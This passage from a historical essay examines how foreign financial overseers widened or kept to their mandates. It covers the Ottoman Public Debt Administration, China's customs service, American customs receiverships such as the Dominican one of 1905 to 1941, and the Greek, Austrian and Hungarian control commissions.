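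The OPDA therefore started with a much wider mandate than the Caisse had in 1876. It collected taxes with its own staff, most of whom were Ottoman subjects. With the government's consent, it could also try to make the country more prosperous, and it used this power to promote salt exports to India and introduce new methods in the silk and wine industries. The decree allowed for these activities, although they can look like scope creep if the OPDA is seen as only a collector.

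The OPDA's work grew mainly through later agreements. Foreign companies would build railways in the empire only if the government promised them a minimum income for each kilometre of track, and lenders wanted similar security for new loans. The government pledged further taxes and gave the OPDA the job of collecting them, which made the foreign administration larger each time. Better loan terms help to explain why the government agreed. According to *The economic policy of the Ottoman Empire (1876-1922)* (Ecchia, 2010), the treasury received just over half of the face value of its loans between 1854 and 1874, and 89 per cent between 1881 and 1914.

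An amendment of 1903 also benefited both sides. Under the original decree, the government received no share of any increase in the ceded revenues, so it had little reason to pay for catching salt smugglers. The amendment fixed the annual sum for the old debt and gave the government three quarters of any surplus. In return, the government did more to suppress smuggling, which let the OPDA deal with evasion without raising a larger force of its own.

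The Ottoman government had less choice about the Macedonian surcharge, an increase in import duties from 8 to 11 per cent. In 1905 the European powers demanded a foreign financial commission for Macedonia, an Ottoman region where they wanted reforms. When the government refused to recognise the commission, they sent their delegates anyway and occupied two Ottoman islands. The two sides agreed on the surcharge in 1907. The Ottoman Public Debt Administration was to collect it, with a quarter going towards the debt and the rest to Macedonia.

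The Globalist concludes that the OPDA's council had become a direct agent of the major powers, while Ecchia says it collected the surcharge on behalf of the Ottoman finance ministry. Both can be right, because the surcharge was an Ottoman tax and the powers had insisted on how the government would spend the revenue. The OPDA had gained a purpose that had little to do with its bondholders, which makes this the clearest case of mission push in its history.

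### From a quarter of Ottoman revenue to a half?

By 1912 the Ottoman Public Debt Administration (OPDA) employed more people than the Ottoman finance ministry. Estimates of its share of state revenue also suggest that it grew greatly, but they are hard to compare.

| Date | Estimated share | What the estimate describes |
|---|---|---|
| 1881 | Just over a quarter | Revenues that the OPDA had the power to collect, according to Stolz |
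| Eve of the First World War | About a third | Revenues under the OPDA's control, according to Ecchia |
| June 1914 | About a half | About 14 million of an expected 28.2 million liras that the treasury would cede to the OPDA |

The last figure comes from 1914-1918-online's *War Finance (Ottoman Empire)* (2017), which relies on a British diplomatic report. It describes almost the same moment as Ecchia's figure of a third, so the two figures must measure different things. The larger sum may include taxes that the OPDA collected for railway companies, newer lenders or Macedonia and then passed on, but neither source settles this. The June figure was also a forecast, made after several years of war. It is safer to say that the share rose from about a quarter to somewhere between a third and a half.

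Even that increase does not measure scope creep, because the OPDA's share could have grown without any new taxes. Ecchia reports that the OPDA's indirect taxes yielded 176 per cent more after thirty years, while the central government's total tax revenue rose from about 16 million to 31 million liras. If everything the OPDA held in 1881 had grown as fast as those indirect taxes, its share would have risen from 25 to about 36 per cent. The provincial payments probably grew more slowly, so 36 per cent is probably too high. Better collection of the original taxes could still account for most of the rise if the true share in 1914 was a third, but if it was a half, the added taxes must have contributed a great deal. The agreements on railways, loans and Macedonia are better evidence of a wider role than either percentage.

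### Why the Ottoman state kept its sovereignty

The OPDA handled a large part of the empire's money for more than thirty years, and no creditor government deposed the sultan over debt or occupied Istanbul to collect it. Tunçer (2015), in *Fiscal Control and Political Cooperation*, contrasts this with Egypt and stresses that the Ottoman government chose to work with its creditors. *Leveraging Foreign Control* argues that foreign administration improved the government's credit because officials in Istanbul were willing and able to cooperate. They wanted cheaper loans and help containing powerful provincial rivals.

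The bondholders needed the Ottoman government to have enough revenue to pay them, while European merchants gained from low taxes. Stolz cites the historian Murat Birdal, who found that the bondholders sometimes supported Istanbul against the merchants' treaty privileges. The OPDA therefore did not simply serve a single European interest.

The Globalist gives more weight to the Ottoman Empire's size and to rivalry among the powers. The empire was harder to take over because it was large and several powers were watching one another. Rivalry alone cannot explain the outcome, since Britain and France were also rivals in Egypt, and Britain invaded without France. Creditor governments also had less to gain from direct control after the bondholders' agreement of 1881, because their citizens were already receiving payments.

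The empire was sovereign, but its trade treaties kept it from raising customs duties without the consent of European powers. In early 1914 the government wanted to raise them by another 4 per cent. France and Russia agreed on certain conditions, but Britain and Germany blocked the increase because they tied it to a dispute over the Baghdad Railway. This restriction would have existed without the OPDA. Ecchia suggests that cooperation with the OPDA also had a drawback, because the OPDA's good credit made it too easy for the government to borrow and put off reform, and by the early 1910s the empire was again close to default.

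During the First World War, the OPDA helped issue paper money, an unusual task for a debt administration. In August 1914 the Ottoman government suspended its debt payments, including those to the OPDA, and officials considered seizing the ceded revenues. The French and British members of the OPDA's council tried to obstruct this because they expected a government without money to stay out of the war, but it joined on Germany's side in November. The Imperial Ottoman Bank, an Anglo-French company, had refused to print paper money for the government, and in December it gave up its monopoly on issuing notes for the duration of the war. In March 1915 the OPDA agreed to help issue them instead. According to 1914-1918-online, it did so because it knew about the plans to seize its revenues and did not want to upset the government.

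By the end of the First World War, about 160 million liras of this paper money had entered circulation. German gold backed the first issue, and German promises backed the rest. The Ottoman Public Debt Administration (OPDA), created to protect creditors, had become the empire's bank of issue because the Ottoman government could threaten it. The OPDA closed after the war. At the Lausanne peace conference, the powers renegotiated the debt and divided it among the empire's successor states.

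### China hires its foreign inspectors

The Chinese customs service began as an emergency measure. In 1854 a rebel group, the Small Swords, captured Shanghai and drove out the Chinese customs collectors. Foreign diplomats feared that their trade treaties would break down if nobody taxed imports, so they appointed temporary foreign inspectors. Horowitz notes in *The Chinese Maritime Customs Service, 1854–1949* that local officials of the ruling Qing dynasty kept the arrangement after the revolt failed. It spread to Canton while British and French forces held that city. In 1861 the Qing government's new foreign office, the Zongli Yamen, decided to take over the service and keep its first Inspector General, Horatio Nelson Lay.

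From then on the service was legally part of the Chinese government, so unlike the Caisse and the OPDA, it worked for the government that hosted it. The foreign inspectors assessed the duty on each shipment, but merchants paid it to Chinese customs banks. Because the inspectors reported their assessments to the central government, it had a firmer hold on customs revenue than on other taxes. Anyone who wanted to steal the revenue also had to deal with two organisations.

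Lay tried to widen his role almost at once. With the Yamen's approval, he bought a flotilla of steam gunboats in 1862 for use against the Taiping rebels. When the ships arrived, Chinese officials learned that the fleet's British commander had agreed in writing to obey only Lay, an arrangement the Yamen had not asked for. Lay also demanded high status within the government and threatened to take over the collection of duties. After a brief discussion with foreign diplomats, the Yamen dismissed him in 1863 and sent the ships back to Britain.

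Lay's successor, Robert Hart, understood what had gone wrong, and in 1864 he told his staff that theirs was "a Chinese, and not a foreign Service". He stayed for more than four decades, and under him the service took on far more than Lay had managed to seize. It maintained harbours and lighthouses. Its statistical department in Shanghai published reports on trade, medicine and the weather on its own press. Customs officers went abroad with Qing missions to investigate the treatment of Chinese labourers in Peru and Cuba, and organised Chinese exhibits at world fairs. From the 1890s the service also developed a national post office.

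At least until 1895, the Qing government seems to have requested or consented to most of the customs service's expansion. Within two years of Hart's appointment, the Yamen asked him to make Beijing his permanent headquarters, a privilege that Lay had demanded without success. Qing officials also used his staff as interpreters, advisers and diplomatic go-betweens, because few Chinese officials then knew the necessary languages. Hart himself created the statistical department. Horowitz does not say who first proposed the lighthouses and harbours. Hart encouraged his foreign officers to suggest improvements but told them to respect the authority of Qing officials, so the service could propose new work while the government kept the power to refuse it.

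After China lost a war with Japan in 1895 and foreign troops suppressed the Boxer uprising in 1900, the government needed large loans to pay the indemnities. It secured them on customs revenue, which it had previously pledged only for smaller loans. The larger debts gave foreign governments a stronger interest in who ran the customs service, and Britain extracted a promise that the next Inspector General would be British. The service also took over collecting "native customs" duties on Chinese shipping.

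The Qing government could still resist. Its officials complained that in forty years Hart had made no serious effort to promote Chinese staff to senior posts. In 1906 the government moved the customs service from the foreign ministry to a new revenue bureau, which reduced the foreigners' influence. Diplomats protested, but the government did not reverse the move, and Hart kept quiet.

### From assessing duties to holding the money

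Hart died in September 1911, and revolution broke out less than three weeks later. Many customs houses were in provinces that had declared independence, and nobody could be sure which government would receive the duties. Hart's successor, Francis Aglen, made an agreement with the foreign representatives, and the desperate government in Beijing supported it. Under the agreement, the customs service would stay united whatever happened in politics. It would also begin collecting the duties itself, and the money would go first towards repaying foreign debts.

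Aglen thus gained the power that had helped lead to Lay's dismissal. The Chinese government consented, but it was losing a civil war and its creditors had a claim on the revenue, so its agreement is weak evidence of what a secure government would have chosen. There was also a real risk that separate provincial customs offices would keep the money and leave China in default.

The customs service kept its new power after the emergency passed. The dynasty fell in 1912, and from 1916 the government in Beijing could hardly control the provinces. Servicing debt became the main business of the customs. Aglen helped to finance the government of President Yuan Shikai, whom he supported, and later made sure that the service was useful to whoever held Beijing. He described the service as practically independent in government finance and ultimately reliant on the foreign powers. He also chose not to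 promote Chinese staff to positions of authority, although many were qualified by the 1910s.

In 1927 the weak Beijing government dismissed him, showing that his independence was less secure than he had thought. Two years later the Nationalists, who by then controlled most of China proper, passed over the British Foreign Office's candidate and made Frederick Maze, Hart's nephew, Inspector General. Maze refused British diplomats' request that he withdraw. China also regained control of its tariffs at the end of the 1920s, and Maze promoted more Chinese officials. Foreign debts still took priority, but the service was again taking orders from the government.

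The return to Chinese control was uneven. After Japan invaded in 1937, Maze kept the customs running in occupied cities and ignored orders to move to the wartime capital. From late 1941 until 1945 there were two services, one led by a Japanese official and the other by an American, L.K. Little, under the Nationalists. Little moved to Taiwan with the Nationalist government in 1949 and resigned the following year. Chinese officers succeeded him. His former deputy, Ding Guitang, stayed on the mainland and worked for a time under the Communists.

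### When the host refused

The three countries differed most in the consequences they faced for refusing foreign oversight. Egypt dismissed its European ministers in April 1879, and the creditor powers removed its ruler by the end of June. The Ottoman government rejected the Macedonian commission in 1905 and lost control of two islands, though it later obtained an increase in customs duties it could not have imposed alone. China dismissed Lay in 1863 and suffered no comparable punishment.

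In Egypt, creditor governments were the main cause of growing foreign control, although the Caisse's commissioners helped start it by insisting on a full inquiry. The Ottoman government and the powers enlarged the OPDA together. The government wanted loans and railways, the powers wanted money for Macedonia, and the OPDA was convenient for both because it already collected taxes well. In China, the government employed Hart itself, and until the 1890s it could let him take on lighthouses without giving up its power to dismiss him.

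The events of 1911 in China suggest that an overseer can do harm even when the host employs it. The customs service kept its legal status, its rules and most of its staff, but it became a debt collector once the revenue was pledged abroad and the government in Beijing could no longer protect its own claim to it. The government's legal authority to dismiss the Inspector General mattered less when using it might cause a default or a foreign intervention.

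These bodies rarely gave up powers unless others forced them to. France and Britain reduced the Caisse's powers when they settled their differences over Morocco, and Chinese governments reasserted control over the customs as foreign influence weakened. The OPDA came closest to giving up power voluntarily in 1883, when it handed its tobacco revenue to a private company in return for a fixed annual payment and a share of the profits.

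## Why did American customs receiverships end so differently?

The overseers of Egypt, the Ottoman Empire and China answered to different authorities, which makes their histories hard to compare, but the United States tried roughly the same thing several times. Arroyo and Maurer (2013), in *Fiscal Receiverships and Charter Cities*, count eight Latin American countries, plus Liberia, where Americans took over some or all of the tax administration between 1904 and the Great Depression. American officials had much the same theory each time. They believed that corruption kept customs revenue low, that low revenue kept governments weak, and that outsiders with no local friends to reward would collect more.

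The Dominican receivership led to a military occupation. Ecuador made its American customs chief an adviser after about two years, and in Panama the State Department gave up after its fiscal agent let the Panamanian government buy him a new car. Arroyo and Maurer lacked the data to include Liberia in the comparison.

### The Dominican receivership of 1905

In 1904 the Dominican Republic was in its fifth year of civil war. American owners of sugar plantations and railways wanted order, and US agents had captured a letter in which an insurgent general asked the German consul for military aid. President Carlos Morales pleaded with the US government to take over the country's customs houses. Theodore Roosevelt did not want an open-ended occupation so soon after the war in the Philippines, and a customs receivership looked much cheaper.

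Under the agreement of 20 January 1905, American officials would collect the customs duties, use up to 55 per cent for debt payments and pass the rest to the Dominican government. The government could not issue new debt or change its tariffs without American approval, so the first mandate already gave the United States two vetoes. The US Senate would not approve the agreement. In March the Dominican finance minister proposed going ahead without a treaty, and a retired American colonel, George Colton, took over the customs.

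Nobody was patrolling the 150-mile border with Haiti. The Dominican government freely admitted that it could not stop the smuggling, according to the general receiver's report on the first 28 months, published by the U.S. State Department (1907). In September 1905 the receivership therefore set up an armed, mounted frontier guard. According to Arroyo and Maurer, it had 118 Dominicans under five American commanders, and enlisted men earned about three times a soldier's pay. The guard also carried mail and performed what the receiver called "quasi-police duty". Smugglers shot and killed two of the seventeen Americans who served in it, and an earlier attack crippled a third.

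Smugglers could also come by sea. In December 1906 the receivership received four motor cutters from New York, armed with rapid-fire guns. The cutters flew the Dominican flag under American officers, and they carried Dominican officials, troops and mail when the Dominican government asked. The receivership also published the country's first reliable trade statistics. It paid two road contractors from a share of the export duties that the Dominican congress had set aside, and the contracts named the receiver as paymaster.

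The guard and the boats expanded the receivership's role through practice, mostly to serve its original purpose, and the host government seems to have welcomed them. But they were expensive, costing almost as much as the customs service itself. Out of $6.85 million in Dominican customs revenue, the receivership spent about $247,000 on the customs service and $219,000 on the guard and the boats.

### The treaty of 1907

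A treaty replaced the temporary arrangement in 1907. The *Convention between the United States of America and the Dominican Republic* (1907), in the U.S. Statutes at Large, describes a settlement in which creditors would take about $17 million for claims with a face value of over $30 million. The Dominican government would pay them with a new $20 million bond issue. Each month the receiver would send $100,000 to the agent for the loan, and the government would get the rest or use it to retire bonds early. If revenue passed $3 million in a year, half the excess would also go towards retiring bonds.

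The fixed payment took about 41 per cent of average collections over the previous 28 months, down from the old 55 per cent. The treaty also limited the cost of collection to 5 per cent of revenue unless both governments agreed to more. The customs service, guard and boats had cost nearly 7 per cent, or just under 6 per cent without the purchase price of the boats. If the limit covered the guard, the receiver now had to cut spending, collect more revenue or ask both governments for permission to exceed the limit.

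Other clauses were looser. The receivership would last until the government retired the last bond, which could take fifty years. The United States would give the receiver whatever protection it found "requisite", which could include a frontier guard or a landing of Marines. Article III barred any increase in the "public debt" without American consent, but the treaty did not define the term or make an exception for emergencies.

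For a few years the arrangement seemed to work. The receiver reported that a revolution in January 1906 collapsed after fourteen days for lack of funds. With Americans in the customs houses, rebels could no longer seize one and live off its takings. State Department officials credited American oversight for the stability, but the Marine Corps historian Breanne Robertson, in *Rebellion, Repression, and Reform*, also credits the popularity of President Ramón Cáceres.

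### From customs revenue to the whole budget

Assassins killed Cáceres in November 1911, and the country went through eight administrations in less than five years. President Taft sent mediators with 750 Marines in 1912. According to Country Studies, President Wilson told the Dominicans in 1914 to choose a president or have one imposed on them.

American demands on Dominican finances grew at the same time. In June 1914, at the suggestion of the provisional president, José Bordas Valdés, the State Department appointed Charles Johnston as "Financial Expert" to help settle the country's debts. The department's appointment letter, *The Secretary of State to Mr. Charles M. Johnston* (1914), cited Article I of the treaty. That article let the American president appoint a receiver, assistants and "other employees of the Receivership" to collect customs duties, but it did not mention a financial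 expert for the whole government.

Early in 1915 Secretary of State William Jennings Bryan, in *The Secretary of State to the Dominican Minister*, asked for the receivership to collect internal taxes too. Johnston would draw up the national budget, and no government payment would be valid without his signature. Bryan also proposed a smaller army, American help in creating a new police force, and an American manager for the telegraphs and telephones.

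His memorandum also shows how far the State Department was already directing the receiver. On the department's orders, the receiver had been paying the Dominican government $5,000 a day since September 1914, whatever the customs houses took in. By the end of the year these payments exceeded the government's share by an estimated $344,600, and the difference had to come from the debt-service fund. The receivership was now making short-term loans to the government under a treaty meant to limit the government's borrowing. A War Department official suggested asking the Dominican congress to ratify the advances, because only the executive had requested them.

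The new president, Juan Isidro Jiménez, resisted. In May 1915 his commissioners left a memorandum in Washington in which they argued that the treaty had never limited a Dominican president's right to appoint customs inspectors (U.S. State Department, *Memorandum on the Appointment of Customs Service Employees*, 1915). The two governments now disagreed even about the original mandate. In November a new American minister, William Russell, arrived with an ultimatum that demanded American financial advisers and an American-controlled police force, and Jiménez refused.

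The following spring Jiménez quarrelled with his war minister, Desiderio Arias, who seized the capital. Marines landed in May 1916. Jiménez resigned rather than join an American attack on his own people. The Marines then occupied the city without a fight because Arias had left during the night.

In June the general receiver took over internal revenue, and a deputy with three assistants took charge of the treasury. An officer of the later military government, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, says they found a deficit of $14,234.63 and months of unpaid salaries. In August they stopped payments under the budget, partly because they could not tell honest claims from fraudulent ones. The officer admits that they also meant to force the Dominican government to accept American wishes. He adds that the people who suffered most had no power to make the government comply.

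According to Russell (1916), in *Minister Russell to the Secretary of State*, the provisional president, Francisco Henríquez, offered to let the receivership go on collecting and spending the revenue if Washington recognised his government and payments resumed, but he would not approve the arrangement permanently. He would also accept an American officer to reorganise the army, but Russell reported in a later telegram that Henríquez considered the police force Washington wanted constitutionally impossible. On 29 November Captain Harry Knapp of the US Navy proclaimed a military government.

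### Did the receivership cause the occupation?

In his proclamation, Knapp gave the breach of the 1907 treaty as a reason for the occupation. The Dominican government had run up new debts without American consent. The United States estimated them at about $15 million, including unpaid salaries, the cost of fighting rebels and compensation for property that rebels had seized. A government in a civil war could hardly avoid such debts, but they violated the treaty. The estimate is also doubtful, because a claims commission later examined about 9,000 claims and awarded only about $4.25 million. In a lecture reported by Dominican Today (2024), the historian Juan Daniel Balcácer called the breach a pretext.

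The receivership also let Washington apply pressure that an ordinary creditor could not. By the summer of 1916 its officials controlled the government's income and could leave ministers, clerks and soldiers unpaid.

There is stronger evidence that the occupation would have been possible without the customs receivership. The receiver himself counted twenty revolutions in the Dominican Republic between 1865 and 1905. American troops took over Cuba in 1906 and Haiti in 1915 with no receivership already in place. Robertson stresses Washington's wish to protect the Panama Canal and its suspicion that Arias was pro-German. The State Department made the demands of 1915, and Washington also made the decision of November 1916.

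The receivership therefore contributed to the occupation by supplying a legal complaint and a way to cut off money, but it was not the main cause. The military government was a replacement rather than the last stage of the receiver's own growth. It suspended congress, banned elections, censored the press and put naval officers in charge of ministries, none of which the 1907 treaty authorised. The receiver's own role did grow five months earlier, when he took over internal revenue on his principal's behalf, with Marines in the capital.

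The occupation brought new roads and schools, and a guerrilla war in the east that lasted until 1921. The occupation was unpopular in the United States too, and the last Marines left in 1924. The receivership continued after they left, and a new convention replaced the treaty of 1907. In 1937 the two governments were considering another draft, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States Diplomatic Papers, 1937* (1937), that would have kept the foreign debt as a charge on customs revenue. American control of Dominican finances ended only in 1941.

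### The other receiverships

The table follows Arroyo and Maurer's accounts of the eight Latin American cases. Some end dates come from a later paper by the same economists, *When Interventions Fail* (Abad and Maurer, 2021).

| Country and start | First mandate | Widest role | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominican Republic, 1905 | Collect customs and pay creditors, with vetoes over new debt and tariffs | Internal revenue and the treasury, then a separate military government | Troops left in 1924, fiscal control ended in 1941 |
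| Cuba, 1906 | Run the whole government | The same | Americans handed back power in 1909 |
| Nicaragua, 1911 | Collect customs and write customs rules, but not set tariffs | The same customs powers, with Marines supporting the government | Marines left in 1933 |
| Haiti, 1915 | Collect customs, supervise the budget and organise a police force | Effective control of the executive and of lawmaking | Marines left in 1934, revenue control ended in 1947 |
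| Panama, 1918 | Control the national treasury | The same on paper, much less in practice | Washington gave up in 1925 |
| Peru, 1921 | Reform the customs and advise on all financial policy | The same on paper, though officials ignored it | President's overthrow in 1930 |
| Bolivia, 1922 | Administer pledged taxes and change some rates | Pressed for higher taxes and audited mining companies | Still auditing in 1930 |
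| Ecuador, 1927 | Run the customs | Some control over tariff rates | 1929 constitution left only an advisory role |

Only the Dominican Republic went from a customs mandate to direct American rule. In Cuba and Haiti, the troops came first. Nicaragua comes closest to the Dominican pattern, since Marines returned in 1912, a year after the receivership began. But the United States had already helped overthrow a president there in 1909.

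Haiti's receivership had a broad mandate from the start. A mob killed the president in 1915, Marines landed, and the new government signed a treaty that included much of what Bryan had just failed to get from the Dominicans. The treaty (text at Haiti Reference, 1915) gave an American financial adviser the job of designing the public accounts, helping to raise revenue and checking which debts were valid. His formal power was mostly to recommend, but extracts at HistoryCentral show that customs money went first to the receivership and the adviser, then to the public debt, then to the American-commanded police force, and only then to the Haitian government. The treaty also copied the 5 per cent limit on expenses, but such limits on paper cannot have meant much while Marines were fighting a guerrilla war to keep the government in power.

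Nicaragua asked for its receivership. The Senate stalled on the treaty, so President Taft authorised the arrangement by executive order, as Roosevelt had done. The collector, Clifford Ham, could write customs regulations but not change tariff rates. Ham's arrival did not raise revenue, because there were no rebel raids on the customs houses for it to stop. Washington had to support the government in other ways. It paid for a canal route and a naval base, but never used the route or built the base.

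In Bolivia, American bankers and Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes pressed for a commission to control the taxes pledged for a $33 million loan. New York banks chose two of its three members. When Bolivia's president hesitated to sign, Hughes warned him that the country's credit would otherwise collapse. Unlike Ham, the commissioners could alter some tax rates within limits, and revenue rose. At least two thirds of the increase in 1923 and 1924 came from new or higher taxes and one large company merger. Audits of the mining companies and other large firms produced only 2.4 per cent of the commission's collections between 1923 and 1930.

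No host was keener than Peru's president, Augusto Leguía, who told the American embassy that he hoped to put an American in charge of "every branch of our government's activities". His customs chief was William Cumberland, an economics professor from Minnesota. Cumberland got a seat on the central bank's board, a weekly meeting with the president and a right to be consulted on all financial policy. But his contract only let him propose hiring and firing customs staff, and officials he dismissed stayed in their jobs and lived on bribes. One man he fired for corruption challenged him to a duel. When he discovered that congressmen were taking a quarter of schoolteachers' pay, the congressmen offered him a share. He left in 1924 to run Haiti's finances.

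Panama is the plainest case of capture among the eight. The first fiscal agent, Addison Ruan, formally had complete control of the treasury, but President Belisario Porras borrowed $150,000 from the United Fruit Company against the banana tax and had a law passed that let ministers draw money without Ruan. Porras then declared Ruan's office unconstitutional, though he had signed the law creating it. American pressure made him back down, but the evasion continued and Ruan resigned in 1922. His successor, Walter Warwick, let the government do almost as it liked, and it bought expensive cars for the president, the cabinet and Warwick.

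Ecuador's military government wanted diplomatic recognition, which Washington had withheld since the 1925 coup. The government put an American, William Roddy, in charge of customs. The United States recognised it in August 1928, and the 1929 constitution took away Roddy's authority.

### Did the Americans raise revenue or keep order?

Abad and Maurer tested the policy using yearly data for Latin American countries from 1900 to 1929. They compared customs revenue per head in years with and without an American intervention, allowing for income, rainfall, export and import prices, and whether the country had a modern navy. In the first year of an intervention, revenue per head was about 17 per cent lower. In a comparison limited to countries where the United States intervened at some point, the fall was about 14 per cent. The estimate for later years suggests a further fall, but it is too imprecise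 to show that there was one.

Falling revenue could have caused an intervention, rather than the other way round. The study therefore used an instrument, a factor that should affect revenue only by making intervention more likely. It chose the sailing distance from each country's main port to Hamburg, assuming that Washington worried most about places German ships could reach easily. This distance changed over time because the Panama Canal shortened the route for Pacific ports during the period. The study again found that revenue fell.

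That test is less reassuring than it looks. Taken literally, it implies that revenue fell by about 75 per cent in the first year, which is hard to believe given the 17 per cent. The canal could also have changed customs revenue directly by rerouting trade, though the authors argue that any such effect should have raised revenue. Distance from Hamburg varies much more between countries than over time, so it may capture other differences between the Caribbean and the rest of the region. The size of the effect is uncertain in any case, since the 2013 draft, which used different data and controls, implied a fall of around two thirds.

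Another problem is that "intervention" covers troops as well as tax officials, so it groups a landing of Marines in Honduras with a customs collector in Managua. The paper reports that its results hold when it counts only cases where American civilians took control of state institutions, but these still include Cuba and Haiti, where the Americans arrived during a collapse. With eight receiverships, a few unusual countries can change the average a lot. Even if the figure of 17 per cent is shaky, the results make it difficult to argue that American management usually raised revenue.

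The evidence on whether intervention brought order is mixed. Coup attempts were more common in the year the Americans arrived, as expected, since unrest often prompted them to intervene. While an intervention continued, the yearly chance of a coup attempt was about 3.5 percentage points lower than without one. But this figure is the sum of two estimates that nearly cancel out, and the sum itself was not tested, so the true effect might be zero. War became more likely when the Americans arrived and did not clearly decline afterwards. The Hamburg instrument cannot be used here, because German interference could cause unrest directly.

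This record is more modest than the receiver claimed in 1907. He was right that losing the customs houses hurt Dominican rebels in 1906, but the rebels later found money in the countryside, and the same receivership was in place through five years of turmoil after 1911. Mitchener and Weidenmier's finding that defaulters under foreign pressure could borrow more cheaply does not contradict Abad and Maurer, because lenders can feel safer even when revenue is smaller if they are paid first.

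Arroyo and Maurer think the Americans disrupted the informal bargains by which officials had collected taxes and put nothing effective in their place. Cumberland's experience in Peru fits this explanation well, since he refused to bargain and officials stopped listening to him. In Cuba, the American governor, Charles Magoon, handed out government jobs to keep the peace, much as his predecessors had. The law professor Mitu Gulati, reviewing Maurer's history of American interventions, suggests that partial control of another country may simply work badly. But revenue also fell in Cuba and Haiti, where the Americans had full control.

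### Why some grew and others faded

Fear of Germany helps explain why Americans arrived in the Dominican Republic, Nicaragua and Haiti, but it explains less after 1918. American officials still worried about German agents in Peru, but Bolivia's receivership had more to do with corruption and a loan, and Ecuador's had more to do with diplomatic recognition.

Investors pushed for several of the receiverships. Sugar companies wanted order in the Dominican Republic, and Standard Oil wanted Peru to raise revenue from something other than oil taxes. Bondholders seem to have mattered less than the word "receivership" suggests. Abad and Maurer note that the United States often arranged large debt reductions and, at least three times, encouraged governments it supervised to default. Lenders could also protect themselves without an overseer in the country, as they did in Honduras in 1926 by collecting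 a pledged tax in New York.

A local invitation made it easier for the Americans to enter but did not determine what happened next. Morales invited them into the Dominican Republic, and a later government there lost its independence. But an overseer who owes his position to one president may have little support under the next. Leguía invited the Americans into Peru, and their role there ended as soon as he fell.

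The best explanation for the Dominican expansion is that control of customs did not produce a stable government, so American officials asked for the internal taxes, then the budget, then the police. Narrow mandates also failed in Peru and Panama, but the overseers there were ignored, co-opted or withdrawn. Failure led to wider powers where the United States was prepared to use force, and its willingness to do so changed over time. Warren Harding won the 1920 presidential election after campaigning against the Dominican and Haitian occupations. The receiverships in Peru, Bolivia and Ecuador all began after that election, so their milder endings may be due as much to American voters as to the mandates.

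## Which financial overseers kept to their task?

American readiness to use force explains much of what happened in the Caribbean. But six great powers jointly supervised Greek finances from 1898, and none of them took over the country to collect its debts. Overseers like the one in Greece are easy to miss when looking for scope creep, because their roles changed so little.

### Greece's commission of diplomats

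Greece defaulted in December 1893 and negotiated with its creditors for years without result. In 1897 it lost a short war against the Ottoman Empire, which demanded four million Turkish pounds before it would leave Thessaly. Greece could not borrow that much alone, so Britain, France and Russia agreed to guarantee a loan if Greece accepted foreign control of some of its revenue. Schönhärl explains in *Bis repetita non placent* (2017) that Germany pushed to make Greece pay its older debts under the same deal. The resulting International Financial Commission had one diplomat each from Britain, France, Russia, Germany, Italy and Austria-Hungary.

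The commission received the income from the state monopolies on salt, petroleum, matches, playing cards, cigarette paper and Naxos emery, along with tobacco and stamp taxes and the customs duties of Piraeus. These made up about 35 per cent of the state's revenue. A Greek company collected the money under the commission's supervision. The commissioners could veto changes to the laws on these revenues, except those on customs duties. They could also block new banknotes, and each year they destroyed two million paper drachmas.

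The mandate included a temporary say over borrowing. The 1898 loan convention, published by the FCDO (Britain's foreign ministry), allowed Greece to issue up to 20 million francs of bonds to cover its deficits if the commission approved. That option expired after 1903.

The commission had the same reasons to expand as the Dominican customs receiver. Fraud and smuggling cost the Greek treasury an estimated two to six million drachmas a year, out of roughly 90 million, and the bondholders received a share of any surplus. The commissioners asked for coastguards, more customs posts and stricter checks, but ministries delayed the proposals or parliament rejected them. The government dismissed the local employees whom the commissioners thought most capable and gave their jobs to its favourites.

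Schönhärl shows that the commission overseeing Greek finances could enforce little, although the National Archives' *Echoes of the past* describes it as having the power to administer them. The commission had no armed force of its own, but one of the powers might have sent a gunboat. It also had no money to hold back, because Greece had received the loan before carrying out any reforms.

The Greek commission also had less need for new powers than the Dominican receiver. Greece owed its old creditors nine million gold francs a year, which cost 14.85 million drachmas at the settlement's exchange rate of 1.65 drachmas to the franc. By 1910 the two currencies were level and the same payment cost nine million drachmas, a saving of almost six million that didn't depend on catching smugglers. The Foundation of the Hellenic World, a Greek cultural institution, credits the commission's restrictive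 policy for the drachma's recovery. Schönhärl also lists good harvests, money sent home by emigrants and Greeks buying back their country's bonds.

The commission's role did grow in two ways. It took on more revenue as Greece took out more loans, including one for railways in 1902 and a much larger one in 1914. Greece pledged a tobacco surtax and the customs duties of six more ports. In the 1920s the commission also serviced loans for settling refugees from Turkey. These additions were made by amendment, and they left the commission doing much the same job with more money. Each loan also extended its life. It operated until the German occupation of 1941 and legally existed until 1978, although Greece had been paying its creditors directly since the war.

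The commission's power over money shrank. In 1920 Greek voters brought back King Constantine, whom Britain and France opposed, and the Allies cut off credits they had promised during the First World War. The National Bank of Greece had already issued drachmas against those credits. It now printed many more to pay for a war in Asia Minor, without asking the commission. The governments behind the commission could put pressure on Greece by refusing to lend, so they had no need to widen the commission's role. The fact that an overseer's role stayed the same is therefore weak evidence that the host country was free from foreign pressure.

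Greece also shows that a new body can take on work that an older one does not. *The Genevan Intervention and the Man in the Middle* describes the commission that settled the refugees in the 1920s as "a veritable 'government within a government'". Its task was broad from the start, so this was not scope creep, but anyone who watched only the older commission would have missed the new one's wider role.

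### Commissioners who went home

Austria's overseer began with far more power. After the First World War the country suffered hyperinflation, and the League of Nations organised a rescue. According to the historian Jamie Martin, bankers wanted something close to the Ottoman debt administration. League officials objected that this was unacceptable in a "civilized" European state, but they studied the Ottoman and Chinese systems as models.

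The League sent Alfred Zimmerman, the mayor of Rotterdam, to Vienna as Commissioner-General. He could veto the Austrian budget, and could withhold loan money if reforms fell behind schedule. Martin cites the historian Anne Orde's view that the League had more control over Austrian finances than the equivalent bodies had in the Ottoman Empire or China. The mandate already covered the main decisions on spending, so there was little need to widen it. League officials also saw the arrangement as a buffer, because creditors could take complaints to Geneva instead of asking their governments to invade.

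Zimmerman left in mid-1926. Under the Geneva Protocols of 1922, which set up the scheme, his functions were to end when the League's Council found Austria's financial stability assured. This test was looser than a fixed date because someone had to judge what "assured" meant. He stayed well beyond the two years planned for balancing the budget, as the protocols allowed. Even a completed mandate may be followed by another, as when the League sent a representative back to Vienna after the banking crisis of 1931.

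Hungary's programme ran from 1924 to 1926 under Jeremiah Smith, a lawyer from Boston. Its aim was to balance the budget by the middle of 1926. Hungary did so early, and Smith left on schedule. A budget balance is easier to measure than financial stability, but a government can reach it because of a good harvest or by delaying payment of its bills, and reaching it does not show whether the improvement will last.

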